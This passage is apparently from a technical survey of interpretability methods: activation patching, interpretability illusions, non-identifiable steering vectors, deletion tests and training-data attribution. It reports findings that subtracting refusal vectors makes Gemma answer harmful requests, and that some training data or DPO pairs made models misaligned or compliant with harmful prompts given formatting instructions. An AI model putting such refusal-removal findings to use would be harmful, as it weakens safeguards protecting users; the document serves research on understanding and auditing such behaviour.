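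The number of undetectable rules grows with the number of sites. A cubic formula in two variables has 10 coefficients, and single-site patching can determine only 7 combinations of them when B depends linearly on A. With five sites, the formula has 56 coefficients, and single-site patching can determine only 16 combinations. In real models, B's response is never exactly linear, so single-site patching provides some evidence about the missing terms, but this evidence is usually weak. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, the interaction predicted from the connection between the sites was at least ten times more visible, in mean square, when the sites were patched together than when only one was patched.

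The direct test is to measure B's effect before and after changing A. Let Y(u, v) be the output when A's output is u and B's is v, with 0 standing for the unpatched value. The change in B's effect is

[Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)].

Kadu and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small for Name Mover heads and the upstream S-Inhibition heads, which make Name Movers attend less to the repeated name. For each pair of heads and each prompt, they tried 256 combinations of replacement outputs. In the median run, the root mean square change in the Name Mover's effect from changing the S-Inhibition head was 2.62% of the effect's typical size. The largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small change in all eight sentence templates.

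The effect carried over well in this case, but Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory because a planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive. They also set the Name Mover's output to chosen values, so the experiment left out the S-Inhibition heads' main known influence, changing what the Name Movers write.

This small change is compatible with L9H9's large interaction because Kadu and colleagues changed one upstream head and left the rest of the prompt's information the same, whereas the −2.281 figure covers everything that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, including the response of later heads.

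### Patching along a direction

Researchers can also patch only the projection on a vector. Let h′ be the activation in the corrupted run, v̂ the unit vector, and p and p′ the projections in the clean and corrupted runs. The patched activation is

h′ + (p − p′)v̂.

This resembles steering, but the size of the intervention comes from a real difference between two prompts. The result estimates how much of the input's effect passes through the vector.

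In the two-number model, y = 2a and v = (1, 2). Feature X2 writes (0, 2), so its total effect on y is zero. The projection onto v is 1.789 when only X2 is present. To find X2's indirect effect through v, we patch that projection into the empty state (0, 0). The state becomes (0.8, 1.6), and y rises from 0 to 1.6.

Patching the other way is the same as ablating v in the X2-only state. That lowered y from 0 to −1.6, so the effect is again 1.6. Because the output is linear, the interaction is zero and the pure and natural indirect effects agree. The direct effect, through the direction at right angles to v, is −1.6, which cancels the indirect effect. Tracing the gradient gave the same two numbers, so replacing the gradient with a real intervention hasn't solved the problem.

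The error again occurs because v mixes a and b. The difference in b determines the size of the change the patch makes, and part of that change is to a.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They call a direction like b disconnected, because changing it can't affect the output. A direction like a is dormant, because it could affect the output but doesn't vary between the inputs being compared. Patching along a mixture of the two can change the output as if the mixture represented the feature, though patching along either one alone does nothing.

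Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. An input of x produces three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. Only the third number carries the signal, because the first isn't connected to the output and the second is always 0. Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and we patch in the value from an input of 5 along the direction that weights the first two numbers equally. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces exactly the output for an input of 5, even though it leaves the third number unchanged.

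Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture gives the largest effect under these conditions. In the two-number model, an equal mixture would raise the effect of patching X2 from 1.6 to 2. A method that searches for the direction with the strongest patching effect may therefore select such a mixture. The problem can also arise without a search, since v in the two-number model came from a difference of means.

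### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in a real model, GPT-2 small, again using the task with Mary and John. To do this task, the model has to represent whether the repeated name came first or second. Attention heads write this information to the residual stream, and earlier research had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They trained one direction inside that MLP and another in the residual stream after it.

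They then split each direction into a connected part, which affects later computation, and a disconnected part, which does not. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name, and how often the model switched to the other name. A reduction of 100% leaves the two names tied on average.

| What was patched | Reduction | Predictions switched |
|---|---|---|
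| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction had a substantial effect, but patching the whole MLP activation, which includes that direction, slightly favoured the right answer. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, while the residual stream direction kept almost all of its effect in the same test.

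This is encouraging for behaviour vectors, which researchers usually take from the residual stream. The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it ignores at least three quarters of the dimensions it receives, but the residual stream has no single output matrix like this. A behaviour vector can still mix features, as in the two-number model, if the contrast set lets two of them vary together.

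### A dispute over what counts as an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test for disconnected parts can reject even a good direction. In the network that copies its input, the third hidden number carries the signal, so patching its value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But this direction is not purely connected. By their calculation, patching only its connected part gives 1.8, or 20% of the intended change.

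The 20% depends on leaving the connected part at its shortened length. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the connected part to that length gives an output of 5. The illusory direction also gives 5, because the output combines the three hidden numbers in only one way, so both directions have the same connected part. The test still doesn't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, though for a different reason than Wu and colleagues give. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

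They argue more broadly that inputs move a model's activations along certain directions, and that there is no reason to expect those directions to contain only components that later layers use. A representation can therefore have a large disconnected part, which later layers ignore, and still be the one the model uses.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. To them, switching 4.2% of predictions looks like a failure to find anything, since they often see rates around 85% in their own work. The logit difference can fall by a large percentage even when the probabilities barely change. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that consistently removes half of the difference is important even if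 it takes three such components to change the answer.

A second experiment, on recalling facts, has a clearer weakness, because Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may only insert the other answer. The risk grows with more flexible methods. Sutter and colleagues, cited in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, showed that a sufficiently flexible method can match any network to any algorithm.

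The two groups mostly agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the position of the names, the directions they found switched 70% of predictions in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about how to interpret the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer could contain two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel each other out. They consider this implausible because the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two components that communicate.

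The result for the whole MLP matters most for attribution. Replacing everything the layer computes doesn't move the model towards the other name, so the layer is not an important route for this information on ordinary prompts, even if patching along one of its directions has an effect. The same check works for a behaviour vector. If an input has a large indirect effect through the vector and an equally large opposite effect through everything else, the researcher should look for inputs that change one effect without the other. Without such inputs, there is little reason to treat the two as real, separate routes. In the two-number model, X2's effects of +1.6 and −1.6 remain equal and opposite as its strength changes.

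### Assumptions behind an indirect effect

A patching result can be read as the share of an input's effect that normally passes through a direction only if the contrast between the prompts is fair. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways to corrupt a prompt. They either replaced the key words with similar ones, as in the Eiffel Tower example, or added random noise to the key words' embeddings. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the peak effect of the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with similar words.

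Noise also seemed to disrupt the model in unrelated ways. On the names task, it made a head that normally helps detect the repeated name look harmful, and the head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words instead of adding noise. For the professor, "student of medicine" would be a fairer comparison.

The patched activation should also be one the model could reach. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that, for most shapes of natural activations, patching single coordinates will eventually produce an activation the model can't reach. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Both (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are inside it, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside. Vaidyanathan and colleagues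 avoid mean ablation because no input produces the average activation, which leaves the pure indirect effect and the interaction undefined.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, checks patched activations with the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural activations. It flags an activation if D is above 2, and treats the patch as suspect if it also has a sizeable effect. The average of D² over natural activations equals their number of dimensions, so the threshold has to rise with the size of the activation.

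This check would miss the more misleading patch in the two-number model. Suppose X1 and X2 are each present half the time, independently of each other. All four natural states then have D = 1.41. Patching a zero projection into the X2-only state gives (−0.8, 0.4), which has D = 2.67, so the check flags it. But the patch that made X2 look influential gives (0.8, 1.6), which has D = 0.85, closer to the average than any natural state. The model would be in this state if both features were present at 80% strength, so the patch has in effect switched on X1. A patched state should therefore be one that the input of interest could produce by itself, which a general test of naturalness can't establish.

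Finally, the interaction must be small or the researcher must measure it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that it equals

δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where δ_M is the change in the component's output, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output. In the example with y = m + b + 2mb, both changes are 1 and the relevant second derivative is 2, which gives the interaction of 2. The interaction is therefore small when the two prompts produce similar activations or when the later layers respond almost linearly. It was essentially zero in 99 of 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs to test interpretability methods. Success on such benchmarks may thus say little about patching in trained models.

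Choosing very similar prompts reduces the interaction but can hide components that matter. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, the natural ranking left out all four heads of one type that help detect the repeated name, although one of them ranked second when the corrupted prompt had no repeated name. Swapping the names leaves a repetition in both prompts, so comparing them can't show what detecting it contributes.

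It is safer to choose prompts that suit the question and measure the interaction. For a behaviour vector, this takes the two ordinary runs and two patched runs, one each way. If the four outputs were those in the table for m and b, the researcher could report that 25% of the credential's effect passes through the vector alone, 25% bypasses it and 50% requires both routes.

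## Is there a single direction to which the behaviour belongs?

An alignment score depends on the vector used to compute it. If many vectors produce the same behaviour, they can give the same input different scores, and we need a reason to prefer one vector's scores over another's. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that we can't find that reason in a model's outputs.

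### Directions that later layers ignore

The Jacobian J contains the rate at which each output logit changes with each entry of the activation. For small α, adding αv to the activation changes the logits by about αJv. Suppose small steps along some direction v₀ have almost no effect on the logits because Jv₀ = 0. Such directions form the null space of J. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same steering effect to this approximation. The same is true if any multiple of v₀ is added to v, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

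In the two-number model, where y = 2a, the output ignores b. Adding (1, k) therefore raises y by 2 whatever the value of k, but the alignment scores of X1 and X2 depend heavily on k:

| Vector | Change in y | Cosine with (1, 0) | X1's share | X2's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 0.447 | 20% | 80% |
| (1, 10) | 2 | 0.100 | 5% | 95% |
| (1, −0.25) | 2 | 0.970 | 200% | −100% |

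We can't determine which row is right by steering. A high cosine similarity doesn't help much either, since the last vector is almost parallel to (1, 0) but gives X2 a share of −100%.

A recipe such as difference of means still produces one definite vector, but successful steering doesn't confirm that vector over its equivalents. This argument applies only to adding vectors. How much ablation removes depends on the activation's projection on the vector, so the part of the vector that has no effect on y when added can change the result. When only X2 is present, ablating (1, 2) wrongly lowers y below 0, while ablating (1, 0) leaves it at 0. In this model, (1, 0) is the only direction whose ablation sets y to 0 in every state. Ablation on varied inputs can therefore distinguish vectors that steering can't.

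### Experiments on two models

Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for equivalent vectors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, they computed a difference-of-means vector v from 50 pairs of prompts at the model's middle layer. They then added a random unit vector orthogonal to v, and used classifiers to compare the text the model wrote with and without this addition.

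The difference was measured by Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores, and values below 0.2 were treated as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

A second experiment compared v with the first principal component of the activations from the same pairs. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet d was below 0.2 in eight of the ten comparisons and no higher than about 0.25 in the others. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where the vectors pointed more than 90 degrees apart but d was only 0.19.

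These results are weaker than they look. In the first experiment, the random vector had length 1, but v kept its original length, which the paper doesn't report. If v had length 10, their sum would have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with v, so the experiment would have compared two almost identical vectors.

Venkatesh and Kurapath did match the lengths in a separate test, which measured the distance between the logits from different runs. Adding the random vector moved the logits 54–105% as far as adding v to the unsteered model did. If the random directions had no effect on later layers, the logits would barely have moved.

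They emphasise a different comparison in the same test. Adding the random vector to v moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing v with a random vector. But replacing a vector with another of equal length at right angles to it is a change √2 times as long as adding the new one. From length alone, we would therefore expect a ratio of about 0.71, and Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's ratios were lower, largely because v moved Llama's logits further than a random vector did. That suggests v is special in Llama rather than interchangeable with other vectors.

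Two vectors can also appear equivalent because neither has much effect on the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath's tables compare the trait scores of steered outputs only with each other, and the unsteered model appears only in a graph of scores at different steering strengths. Weak effects are a particular concern for the principal components, because their sign is arbitrary (if u is the first principal component, so is −u). Unless the researchers chose the signs to match v, principal-component vectors with strong effects should have pushed some traits the wrong way and produced large differences. The small differences suggest that at least some of the vectors barely changed the trait.

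The results also varied more in another test on new topics and genres. For truthfulness and agreeableness, d reached about 0.7 even on familiar prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to variable classifier scores, but more variable scores would normally lower d by increasing its denominator.

### Ignored on one prompt or on all of them

The paper defines two vectors as equivalent only if they give the same outputs on every prompt and at every strength. But its proof uses a linear approximation, so it covers only small steps. The proof also treats J's null space as the same for all prompts, although J depends on the prompt.

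Normalisation can make the null space differ between prompts. Suppose the activation before the last normalisation step is (3, 4) on one prompt and (4, −3) on another. A small step along (3, 4) has no effect on the first prompt, because normalisation removes the change in length, but it can change the output on the second. The reverse is true of a step along (4, −3), so the two null spaces have no direction in common.

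Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that more prompts wouldn't help, because the model's weights make it respond to the same small set of directions each time, but they didn't measure whether it does. Suppose Llama responded to only 57 of its 4,096 dimensions on each prompt, as they estimate for one layer. If those dimensions varied freely between prompts, 72 prompts could be enough to leave no direction that the model always ignores. The dimensions probably vary somewhat between prompts, but not freely.

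The figure of 57 is doubtful because it counts the dimensions in which activations varied noticeably over 200 prompts, not the dimensions to which later layers respond. Makelov and colleagues describe dormant directions, along which activations hardly vary between inputs but which can still affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check whether the two kinds of null space coincide. Their theorem is correct for small steps on one prompt, but their experiments don't establish that large families of vectors are equivalent across prompts.

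### Dissimilar vectors with similar effects

Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence, because they show that each of their vectors changes behaviour. They compared their difference-of-means refusal vector with two vectors trained at the same layer, one to make example responses more probable and the other to favour the desired response over a contrasting one. The cosine similarities between the three vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. In Gemma 2 2B, subtracting any of them raised the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 0% to at least 80%. Adding any of them reduced compliance with harmless requests from 99% to 3% or less.

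Cheng and colleagues compared the most important connections between components for two vectors and found that roughly 90% or more of the smaller set appeared in the larger one. The connections chosen for one vector also accounted for most of the other vectors' effect, while random sets twice as large accounted for less than 10%.

The three vectors probably share a small part that produces most of their steering effect. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have cosines of about 0.02, so even 0.10 is a real similarity. Cheng and colleagues set about 85% of the entries in the Gemma vectors to zero and kept most of the steering effect. The remaining entries overlapped between vectors more than expected by chance. Similarly, (1, 2) and (1, 0) would have the same effect if only the first entry affected the output.

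However, Cheng and colleagues trained two of the three vectors partly on answers that the model wrote while steered by the third, so some of the agreement between the vectors may come from this shared source.

Vectors at right angles can also share an active part. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but both raise y by 2. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) reports what may be a real case. Yap built vectors for five traits of a model that uses tools: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. No two had a cosine above 0.086, yet all five, even the one for deference, made the model more likely to finish a task without asking the user for help.

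This is weak evidence that the vectors are equivalent. Most of them act at different layers, which makes their cosine similarities hard to interpret. Only the tool-use and risk-taking vectors share a layer, and their effects differed. The tool-use vector led to many more web searches at its highest strength, while the risk-taking vector mainly stopped the model from using tools. Yap's measure of autonomy counts a run with no tool calls as autonomous because it contains no questions to the user, so a model that had stopped acting could also score highly.

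Vectors that improve the same ability can differ greatly between layers yet have similar effects at the end of the network. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding a vector at layer 14 raised average accuracy from 14.3% to 40.0%, and adding one at layer 19 instead raised it to 38.4%. At layer 19, the change caused by the layer-14 vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the vector trained there. But at the end of the network, the average changes caused by vectors from different layers had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with each other, except for the vector trained at the last layer.

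At layers 14 and 15, Sinii and colleagues trained further vectors orthogonal to the original, and accuracy fell with each additional one. But they cite earlier work that found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that make a model write code. The number of good substitutes may therefore depend on the behaviour, the model and how researchers search for them.

### Cosines depend on the coordinates

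Two vectors can have a low cosine without differing in any way that affects the model's behaviour. If we divide every value of b in the two-number model by 10, the output is still 2a, so the model's behaviour is unchanged. But (1, 2) becomes (1, 0.2), and its cosine with (1, 0) rises from 0.447 to 0.981. X2 now writes (0, 0.2), and its share of the projection falls from 80% to 4%.

Gradient-based effects don't depend on how the activation entries are scaled. If we shrink an entry tenfold and adjust the later weights to compensate, the output's slope along that entry becomes ten times steeper, so the product of the slope and the change in the entry stays the same. An alignment score does depend on the scaling, because it multiplies two activation vectors and the entry shrinks in both.

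*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that invertible linear changes of coordinates preserve the information in activations but can change the cosines between them. In a transformer, normalisation limits the choice of coordinates because it divides by an activation's ordinary length. Most stretches would change what the model computes, while rotations preserve both lengths and cosines. The ordinary dot product is therefore not completely arbitrary, but directions of equal length can still have very different effects on the output.

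*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the choice of inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles, matters more for some claims than for others. Computing a difference of means doesn't require an inner product, but finding the first principal component does, because rescaling an entry changes its share of the variance. An alignment score is itself an inner product, so it requires one even if the vector is a difference of means.

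One proposal is to choose an inner product that reflects what concepts mean. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes the causal inner product introduced by Park and colleagues. It requires concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, to be at right angles. Park and colleagues work with the vectors that the last layer uses to compute each token's logit. A concept's direction is the difference between the vectors for two tokens that differ only in that concept. In their main example, the inner product of two such directions x and y is

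xᵀC⁻¹y,

where C is the covariance of these vectors over the vocabulary. Changing the coordinates changes C in a way that leaves the result the same. The inner product also converts the direction that measures a concept in the output into one that can be added to the activations to change it.

The evidence for this choice of inner product is limited. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that even random concepts can be nearly at right angles in a high-dimensional space, so finding independent concepts at right angles doesn't show much. The method is also difficult to apply to sycophancy at a middle layer, because no pair of tokens differs only in sycophancy. An inner product based on the covariance of the activations would also give the same result in any coordinates, but it could rank the inputs differently.

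### Narrowing the choice

Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest constraints such as sparsity or independence, but they don't test whether these would identify a unique vector. Another constraint is to consider only differences between activations that real inputs produce. In the two-number model, this excludes (1, 10), because no change in the features moves the state that way. It doesn't exclude (1, 2), because the state moves by that amount when both features appear together. To separate that vector from (1, 0), a researcher has to vary X1 and X2 independently.

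Testing on many prompts can also distinguish vectors that appear equivalent on a single prompt. The best prompts are those where the candidates are most likely to have different effects. This test is still needed when the vectors have high cosine similarity. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that two latents with nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects, to a first approximation, if the Jacobian varies between inputs.

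The best evidence would come from identifying a later computation that uses the direction. The state-editing experiment by Shih and colleagues came close, because the model applied its next move to the edited state. For behaviours without a known update rule, researchers can examine what individual attention heads do with a vector. Cheng and colleagues multiplied each refusal vector by the matrices that determine a head's output for that vector, then looked at which tokens the result promoted most strongly.

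For one head in layer 16 of Gemma, all three vectors promoted words related to "forbidden", including a trained vector whose own most promoted tokens were meaningless. For another head, in layer 25, only two of the three promoted words related to harm. The vectors therefore agree at some heads and not at others, which a single cosine can't show. The words are only suggestive, because Cheng and colleagues selected them from each head's top 20, and a head can promote relevant words without being important to the behaviour.

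When researchers don't know which components of the model use the direction, they can still compute alignment scores with several vectors that steer equally well. If a professor's credential accounts for 80% of the projection on one vector and 20% on another, successful steering gives no reason to prefer either figure.

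## Does removing what the score flags remove the behaviour?

The most direct way to check an alignment score is to remove the highest-scoring feature, rerun the whole model, and measure the behaviour again. In the two-number model, deleting X2, the higher-scoring feature, leaves the output unchanged, which reveals the error that steering and ablation did not.

Researchers have run this check on prompts by deleting passages and rerunning the model, and on training data by deleting examples and retraining the model.

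### Deletion tests for prompts

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* describes two tests. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output measure Y when we delete the highest-scoring tokens, and sufficiency is the drop when we keep only those tokens. If the scores are right, comprehensiveness should be large and sufficiency small. Unlike the deletion scores defined earlier, these tests measure the behaviour instead of the projection, and they remove all the top tokens together, so they can detect redundant causes.

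Almost any deletion damages a prompt, so a drop means little without a comparison. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare the top tokens with 50 random sets of the same size. For each set, they compute

share retained = (Y(kept tokens) − Y(empty)) / (Y(full text) − Y(empty)).

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive-sentiment score of 0.78 and an empty review 0.50, a difference of 0.28. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which is 0.22 above the empty review, so these two words retain 79% of the signal. If they retain more of it than 46 of 50 random sets of words do, their win rate is 92%. A win rate below 50% means the scores pick worse tokens than chance.

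Comparing a score with the results of random deletions can reverse the conclusion drawn from the score alone. In a related test on written-out reasoning, deleting the steps ranked as important for a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave a high comprehensiveness of 0.86 on a sentiment task, but this beat random deletions only 20% of the time.

Deletion also creates unnatural text, such as the review "gorgeous seductive", so the model may be responding to the broken grammar as well as to the missing words. Basu and Chakraborty repeat each test but fill the gaps with words from other examples, excluding any that would give away the answer. In the film example, the share retained falls to 39% and the win rate to 68%. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate of attention scores fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement words. But on long film reviews,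 the same model's win rate rose from 71.3% to 91.8%, probably because deleting 80% of a long text does so much damage.

In deletion tests, scores did worse than chance in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method. Most of these cases involved gradient scores that ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest.

Other results are more favourable. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) found that its rankings beat random ones on 91% of targets when it deleted tokens and on 78% when it inserted them. Completeness, meaning how closely the scores add up to the change in output, was only weakly correlated with success (−0.26 and −0.22), so it is poor evidence that a ranking will pass. *DePass* (2025), which computes scores by decomposing the model's forward pass, outperformed other attribution methods on comprehensiveness and sufficiency in several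 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

Some tests don't require choosing how many tokens to delete. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) overwrites prompt sentences one after another, highest score first, and measures the area under the curve of output probability. Such tests use only the order of the scores, so they penalise scores that are spread evenly over many words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a little noise is enough to reorder the words in that case.

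A ranking can also pass these tests even if its scores poorly measure each input's share of responsibility for the output. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), hid a sentence containing an invented password in a long irrelevant text, then asked the model for the password. The existing methods they tested gave more than half of the total score to the irrelevant text even in short prompts, and over 90% in prompts of 10,000 tokens.

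Part of this could be because irrelevant tokens far outnumber relevant ones. If 100 relevant tokens each score ten times as much as each of 9,900 irrelevant ones, the irrelevant tokens still get 91% of the total score, yet deleting the 100 top-scoring tokens would remove the password. But this doesn't explain why some methods did hardly better than giving every token the same score.

When a model chooses between two answers, one kind of alignment score equals the deletion effect exactly. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, take the final activation z after normalisation and let v be the difference between the output vectors of the two answer tokens. The gap between the logits is z·v. If deleting a sentence changes z by Δz, the gap changes by

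Δz·v = ‖Δz‖ ‖v‖ cos(Δz, v).

A sentence can therefore change the activation a lot without affecting the answer. On yes-or-no reading questions, the cosine in one open model explained a median of 25% of the variation in another model's deletion effects. The size of the change explained 6.5%, and attention explained at most 0.5%. For comparison, the first model's own deletion effects explained 40%. The equation is exact only because v is the direction the output layer reads, so it doesn't apply to a contrast-set vector from the middle of the network.

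Even a correct score can fail a deletion test if the prompt isn't the only source of the behaviour. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that deletion had a limited effect with every scoring method, because models can produce plausible text from what they learned in training.

### From influence functions to a projection

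Researchers also score training examples against a behaviour vector. Measuring one example's exact effect would mean retraining the model without it, so they often estimate the effect with an influence function. Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss, and we give example z slightly more weight. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from the standard formula for how fast a behaviour measure φ changes:

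influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇φ and ∇L(z) are the gradients of the behaviour measure and of the example's loss with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. For a model with a single weight, ∇φ = 3, H = 2 and ∇L(z) = −4 give an influence of 6. Removing one of 1,000 examples changes that example's weight in the average loss by −1/1,000, so φ should fall by about 0.006. The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss with a single minimum, which language models don't have.

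Usually φ is the loss on one test answer. Kowal and colleagues argue that this favours training examples that merely share words with that answer. Their method, Concept Influence, instead uses the projection v·a on a test prompt, so it estimates how much each example raises that projection. They then simplify it in four steps:

1. They replace H with the identity matrix. This ignores the fact that the rest of the training data resists changes to some weights more than to others.
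2. By the chain rule, the influence is now −vᵀMg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the training example's activation. The matrix M describes how a weight update that changes this activation also changes the activation on the test prompt. They replace M with the identity too, as if the change carried over unaltered, and the test prompt drops out of the formula.
3. They replace −g with a(x, y) − a(x, y′), where x is the training prompt, y the training response and y′ the model's own response. The reasoning is that training moves the activation from the model's current response towards the training response. This gives the projection difference, which earlier work on persona vectors had introduced:

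   score = v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

4. They leave out the model's own response. The result, v·a(x, y), is simply the training text's projection on v (times v's length), and they call it the Vector Filter.

If v has length 1, the training response has a projection of 5 and the model's own response has a projection of 2, the projection difference is 3. An example that shows no more of the behaviour than the model does scores 0, but the Vector Filter could still rank it highly. The paper leaves out the minus sign in the intermediate steps, but the third step needs it because the loss falls in the direction opposite to its gradient.

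Kowal and colleagues call these scores first-order approximations. That description is too strong, because the scores assume that M can be replaced with the identity, and nothing bounds the resulting error. This assumption is least plausible when the training and test prompts have little in common.

The simplifications save a lot of time. The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples, excluding the time needed to compute the inverse of H.

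| Method | What it needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Gradients, H and a test answer | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | Gradients, H, a test prompt and v | 1,170 s |
| Projection difference | v and the model's own responses | 142 s |
| Vector Filter | v | 57 s |

By the paper's calculation, the projection difference is 8.2 times as fast as the gradient-based methods and the Vector Filter 20.4 times as fast.

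### Retraining on filtered data

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. Half of each dataset was benign and half harmful. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained the model and had a judge model rate how "evil" its answers were, from 0 to 100.

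In Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. The two projection methods beat ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. When the training data consisted of faulty maths solutions, the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. We would expect replacing M with the identity to do the most harm in the maths case.

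High-scoring examples were also enough to produce the behaviour. Training on a high-scoring subset of the insecure-code dataset gave an evil rating of about 10, compared with about 1 for the full dataset.

Training on a full dataset of human-written conversations raised an instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the Vector Filter ranked safest also gave a score of 67, but with an evil rating of 0.8. Using less data may explain part of the lower evil rating, since the rating rose with the amount of data.

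A weaker test is whether the top-ranked examples are ones that researchers planted. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced representation gradient tracing. For each example, the method concatenates the activation at the prompt's last token with the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the response's first token. It scores a training example by the cosine similarity between its concatenated vector and that of the bad answer under investigation.

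In Llama-2-7B, 99.6% of the top 100 examples were harmful ones that Li and colleagues had planted, compared with 42.5% for the next best method and 5.6% for ordinary influence functions. But because the joined vector includes a representation of the prompt, a harmful test prompt will tend to match harmful training prompts whether or not they caused the answer. Retraining is still necessary to test whether they did.

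### A harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri, in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), studied a behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public training data. One training stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the accepted one more probable relative to the rejected one. After this stage, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, provided the request came with an instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

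They wrote 150 such prompts with the help of another model and collected responses from the model before and after DPO. They ran both responses to each prompt through the pre-DPO model, averaged each response's activations over its tokens, and took the difference between the two averages. The behaviour vector was the average of these differences across prompts. Adding it to the pre-DPO model's activations made the model comply with harmful requests, but only when the requests included a formatting instruction.

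Xiao and Aranguri scored each of the 378,000 training pairs by subtracting the rejected response's activation from the accepted one's and taking the cosine similarity between the result and the behaviour vector. This score resembles the projection difference, but uses the rejected response in place of the model's own. In most of the highest-scoring pairs, the prompt asked for explicit or insulting writing, the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused.

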